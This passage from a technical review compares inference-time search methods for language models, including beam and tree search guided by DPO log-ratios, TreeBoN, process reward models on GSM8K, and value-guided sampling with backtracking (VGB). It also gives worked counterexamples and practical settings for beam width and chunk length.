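Rafailov and colleagues also used summaries to test beam search. They tuned Pythia 2.8B with DPO at three values of β and had it summarise 256 Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared each summary with the one people had preferred in the dataset. Keeping five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. The researchers interpreted this as over-optimisation of the learned reward.

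This search maximised the tuned model's own log-probability, not the log-ratio, so it looked for text that has a high log-ratio score and is also probable under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that this matches the original training objective, which rewards good text and penalises departures from the reference. Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of search on AlpacaEval, guided by each large model's own probabilities. The four win rates changed by between −1.0 and +0.5 points.

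TreeBoN, Qiu and colleagues' tree search, prunes partial responses with log-ratios but picks the final response with an explicit reward model. It starts with 128 partial responses, keeps the best 32, samples four continuations of each, and repeats this until the responses have four segments. For responses of up to 384 tokens, this amounts to a chunk-level beam search with W = 32, K = 4 and L = 96. The pruning score sums the tokens' log-ratios after dividing each by the token's position. This did slightly better than the plain sum in their comparison, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

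Qiu and colleagues tested TreeBoN on four sets of prompts, three of general chat and one of questions about science textbooks. When the log-ratio came from the better of two model pairs and responses had up to 192 tokens, GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's answers to those of best-of-128 about 60 to 65% of the time. Both methods used the same reward model to make the final choice. When that reward model also did the pruning, TreeBoN was only slightly better than best-of-128, so the gain depends on the log-ratio and not on the tree alone. They also found that the reward model's scores for partial responses poorly predicted its scores for finished ones.

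They also compared other methods with ordinary best-of-16 at roughly equal numbers of generated tokens. TreeBoN won 63.2% of comparisons at 192 tokens and 55.2% at 384. Speculative rejection, which drops weak responses once without branching, won 49.7% and 48.8%, and CARDS, which builds a response from accepted segments, won 51.0% and 49.7%. Each figure has an uncertainty of nearly three percentage points. A tree with eight starting responses won 55% of comparisons against best-of-128 while using 6.3% of the compute.

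The paper's compute comparison slightly favors tree search. It counts the generator and the reward model for best-of-N, and the generator and the DPO model for TreeBoN. The reference model adds no compute here because it is also the generator. But the formula omits the reward model, which TreeBoN also runs on the finished responses. Including it could increase TreeBoN's compute by as much as half, or less if the software reuses computation for shared beginnings.

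### Evidence on reasoning

Qiu and colleagues ran the only reasoning tests among these experiments, on 100 questions from GSM8K. With responses of up to 576 tokens, TreeBoN's solve rate was nine percentage points higher than best-of-N's. TreeBoN used a log-ratio for pruning and an ordinary reward model for the final choice. The tests did not include a comparison with majority voting, which is a strong method on GSM8K.

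A further experiment replaced the ordinary reward model with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an explicit process reward model. It appears to have scored both the tree and the flat samples, so the table compares sampling methods rather than kinds of score. The table gives percent accuracy over three runs for two generators trained with DPO.

| Generator and N | 192 tokens, best-of-N | 192 tokens, tree | 384 tokens, best-of-N | 384 tokens, tree |
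|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow DPO model, 32 | 45.7 | 50.3 | 96.3 | 95.3 |
| RLHFlow DPO model, 128 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| Salesforce SFR model, 32 | 26.7 | 26.3 | 91.7 | 89.0 |
| Salesforce SFR model, 128 | 24.7 | 25.7 | 91.3 | 90.0 |

Tree search helped one generator when responses were limited to 192 tokens. The jump in accuracy at 384 tokens shows that the shorter limit cuts off many solutions before they reach an answer, so a search could gain there just by favoring solutions that reach one quickly. At 384 tokens, tree search was slightly worse than best-of-N in all four cases, though best-of-N left little room for improvement.

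None of these studies compares log-ratio scores with an explicit process reward model in a search on mathematics at equal compute. A fair test would use the same generator and training solutions for both methods. If the log-ratio requires two extra models of the generator's size, the explicit model would score 50% more candidates to equalize compute. The test would also use problems that the generator often fails, since an accuracy of 96% leaves little room for search to improve results.

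### Why search needs a better score than reranking

A search compares solutions at different stages, whereas reranking compares only finished ones. After the same number of tokens, one solution may have reached the last line while another is still restating the problem. Finished solutions also compete with unfinished ones whose scores can still change. Suppose scores rise by 0.02 per token merely because of length. After 200 tokens, a correct solution finishes with a score of 5, while a rambling one has a score of 3. After another 150 tokens the rambling one reaches 6, and a few like it would push the correct solution out of the beam. Even unfinished solutions differ in length if chunks end at step boundaries, which suits mathematics better than splitting equations.

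Pruning mistakes are also permanent. If a search has one good branch and keeps it in each round with probability 0.95, the branch survives eight rounds 66% of the time and twenty rounds 36% of the time. Reranking has this risk only once, because it selects only once. Having several good branches makes the search safer, unless they are so similar that they tend to be pruned together.

The third difficulty is that the score determines which text is scored next. Suppose 16 partial solutions are equally good and their scores differ only by random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is then about 1.8 too high on average. In reranking, this error affects only one choice, but in a search it stays in the sum, so every continuation of that prefix starts the next round with a score about 1.8 too high. The search also moves towards text that the generator rarely writes, where a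 pair has had little training and its scores are less reliable.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ordinary tests of a score largely miss the errors that affect guided search. The reference model writes 20 random binary digits, and every text with a positive reward begins with ten zeros. A value model is exact for the first ten digits, but after that its scores don't show which of the 1,024 possible endings carries most of the reward. Only one in 1,024 samples from the reference model begins with ten zeros, so the value model's average error on such samples is about 0.1%. Guided search, however, uses the accurate early scores to reach the ten-zero prefix, where the later scores are uninformative. Validation should therefore include prefixes that the search has selected.

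### Beam search with exact values

Beam search can fail even with a perfect score. Rohatgi and colleagues show this for the regularized value, which is β times the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's completions, where r is the reward. For a perfectly trained pair, the prefix score equals this value minus the value of the problem alone, so both rank prefixes in the same order.

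In their example, a text consists of H binary digits, and the reference model chooses each at random. For H = 20, a text that starts with 1 earns a reward of 0.5. A text that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and a reward of 0 otherwise. They set β = 1/(18 log 2), or about 0.08, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ equal to 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and $e^{0.5/\beta}$ equal to 512.

| First digit | Rewards of random completions | Average of $e^{r/\beta}$ | Regularized value | Prefix score |
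|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 with probability 1/1,024, otherwise 0 | 257 | 0.445 | −0.032 |
| 1 | Always 0.5 | 512 | 0.500 | 0.023 |

The values stay the same up to the tenth digit, because digits two to ten don't affect the reward. Of the 1,024 possible ten-digit beginnings, the 512 that start with 1 all rank above the 512 that start with 0. A beam search with a width of 512 or less therefore discards every beginning that could earn the full reward, and returns a text with a reward of 0.5. With a width of 513, it would keep one beginning that starts with 0, and could then find the best ending by following the values from the eleventh digit on. For texts of 40 digits, the width must be above 524,288, and every two additional digits double that threshold.

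Sampling chunks instead of trying every digit does not help. With W = 4, K = 4 and chunks of up to ten digits, at least four of the first 16 chunks start with 1 about 99% of the time, and those chunks fill the beam. Simple sampling from the perfectly tuned model does far better. The model writes a text with the full reward a third of the time, so ten samples include at least one such text with probability 98%.

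The values in this example are correct, but they average over completions by a model that almost never writes ten zeros in a row, while the search needs an estimate of the best result it could reach. A much smaller β would move the value towards the maximum and let the search succeed. The problem is not limited to log-ratios. Rohatgi and colleagues give a similar example with ordinary averages of the reward, which explicit models learn from mean labels.

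However, both examples use rewards with more than two levels, and the argument fails if a solution is either right or wrong. The chance of success from a prefix is then the average of the chances after each possible next token. At least one token must match or beat that average, so a search that considers every token and picks the one with the highest exact value never lowers its chance of success. If that chance starts above 0, it must end at 1, because a finished solution has a chance of either 0 or 1. Beam search with a width of one would therefore solve every problem that the reference model can solve. For mathematics graded by final answer, the danger comes from errors in the learned score and from sampling too few continuations. The counterexamples apply more directly to rewards that give partial credit, such as marks for a proof or the share of tests that a program passes.

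### Sampling with backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues propose sampling instead of searching for the highest score. The simple version generates one token at a time, choosing each with probability proportional to the reference model's probability times the estimated value of the resulting prefix. The value is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, without the logarithm. If the values are exact, this produces samples from the ideal tuned model.

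Small errors in the value estimates add up. Suppose any text made up only of the letters a and b is correct, and the value estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a. The sampler then writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 400 letters it writes about 210 a's instead of 200, a shift of one standard deviation, and the bias grows relative to the random variation as texts get longer. Delayed estimates are also harmful. If the value reflects each choice only one token later, it can't help the sampler make that choice, though it does show when the previous choice was bad.

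Their algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), can act on such late information because it can delete tokens. At each step, it assigns a weight to every possible move. The weight for adding a token is the reference model's probability of that token times the estimated value of the resulting text. The weight for deleting the latest token is the estimated value of the current text. Half the time, the algorithm leaves the text unchanged, which the proof requires. Otherwise, it picks a move with probability proportional to its weight.

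Suppose the current text has an estimated value of 0.8 and two possible next tokens, each with probability 0.5. The estimates after these tokens are 0.3 and 0.1, so their weights are 0.15 and 0.05. The weight for going back is 0.8, so the walk goes back 80% of the time. The estimate of 0.8 was too high, since the average over the next tokens is only 0.2. If the estimates were consistent, the weights for going forward would add up to the weight for going back, and each move would be equally likely to go forward or back.

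In the long run, the walk visits each finished text in proportion to the reference model's probability of it times its final value. Errors about unfinished texts affect how long the walk takes, but not this proportion. Rohatgi and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- Suppose the final rewards are exact and every other estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. Then a number of steps that grows with H² and (1 + ε)⁴ brings the distribution of finished texts as close to the ideal one as desired. Here H counts tokens, or chunks if the algorithm works in chunks. A run may end on an unfinished text, so one may have to repeat it about H times.
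- Suppose the final rewards are unavailable and the estimates are only accurate on average over the ideal model's texts. Then VGB still gives most good texts a reasonable chance. Except for a share δ of the ideal model's output, no text is more than 48H(1 + ε)²/δ times less likely than it should be.

The first guarantee needs exact final rewards, which nobody has when choosing among unchecked solutions. The second is loose, with a factor of 21,600 for 20 chunks, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. It matters because the factor grows in proportion to the length, not exponentially. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that a low mean squared error of the regularized value would not be enough for such a guarantee.

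The prefix ratios of a log-ratio pair are always consistent, because each one is exactly the average of the final ratios over the reference model's completions. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not build up in token-by-token sampling with consistent values, and they suggest that this explains why implicitly learned values have seemed to guide sampling better than explicit ones. But when the reference model is the generator, multiplying its probability for a token by the ratio of the tuned model's probability to its own gives the tuned model's probability, so guided sampling is the same as sampling from the tuned model. Backtracking would reach the same distribution more slowly. Backtracking could help when a different generator writes the text, since the values are then no longer consistent with the generator, or when a program can check finished solutions.

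The tests of VGB are small, and none is on mathematics. On the task with the letters a and b, with learned values, VGB came closer to the ideal distribution than token-by-token sampling, and its advantage was larger for longer texts. On strings of 32 matching brackets, neither of two common methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety, although they could use up to 32 candidates per block. In a third task, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB's error in the distribution of test lengths was 70, compared with 92 for token-by-token sampling, but the two methods were about equal in the types of objects and the share of distinct tests. VGB also wrote more coherent sentences without the letter "e", according to GPT-4o-mini. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of these benefits require extra compute. To save time, they also stopped each walk at its first finished text,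 which can bias the results and is not covered by the theory.

### Choosing W, K and L

The best settings depend on the task. With the product WK fixed at 16, Zhou and colleagues got the best movie reviews from W = 1 and K = 16, and the best summaries from W = 8 and K = 2. Short chunks worked best for reviews and medium ones for summaries. Their explanation is that sentiment is visible in almost every phrase, so an early score is reliable, while a summary needs several candidates in case the one with the highest early score turns out badly. Qiu and colleagues found that more rounds of pruning helped on chat prompts, and that the best number of continuations changed with the length limit.

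Mathematics is probably more like summarisation, because a promising start can still end in a mistake. A reasonable first trial is W = 4 and K = 4, with chunks that end at step boundaries. One-token chunks are a poor choice, because the change in score from a single token had almost no relation to success in the test by Gao and colleagues. Chunks of half a solution or more leave few chances to prune and make the search close to best-of-N. One can then use validation problems to compare (W, K) = (1, 16), (2, 8), (4, 4) and (8, 2), which all generate the same number of tokens.

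A common sign of failure is that the beams become nearly identical. This happens even if the scores are random. The chance that two surviving partial solutions continue the same parent is

$$\frac{K-1}{WK-1}$$

in each round, so two beams share a parent after about five rounds on average for W = 4 and K = 4, after about two for W = 2 and K = 8, and after 15 for W = 8 and K = 2. Real scores speed this up, because an early lead passes to all descendants. Counting the distinct first steps and final answers among the W results makes the problem visible. Limiting the number of survivors per parent is one remedy. Another is to run several independent searches and let them vote. A vote among the beams of one search means less, since they may all have inherited the same mistake.

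Scores that rise while accuracy stays flat are also a bad sign. As WK grows, the log-ratio of the returned solution will almost always rise, because the search is built to raise it. If accuracy on validation problems doesn't rise too, the search is finding solutions that the score wrongly favors. Solutions that grow longer as the beam widens, as in the summaries of Rafailov and colleagues, are another sign of this. Two checks help find the cause. Replacing the scores with random numbers shows how much the scores contribute to the result. Completing some discarded prefixes several times shows how often the search discarded a better branch than it kept.

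The last check compares the search with majority voting at equal compute. With W = 4, K = 4 and three models of the same size, a search uses about as many operations as 48 plain samples, so a vote over 16 samples is too weak a baseline. With a 70-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter pair, the equivalent number is about 19. Best-of-16 with the same pair uses about as much compute as the search, and if it does equally well, pruning has added latency without improving the results.
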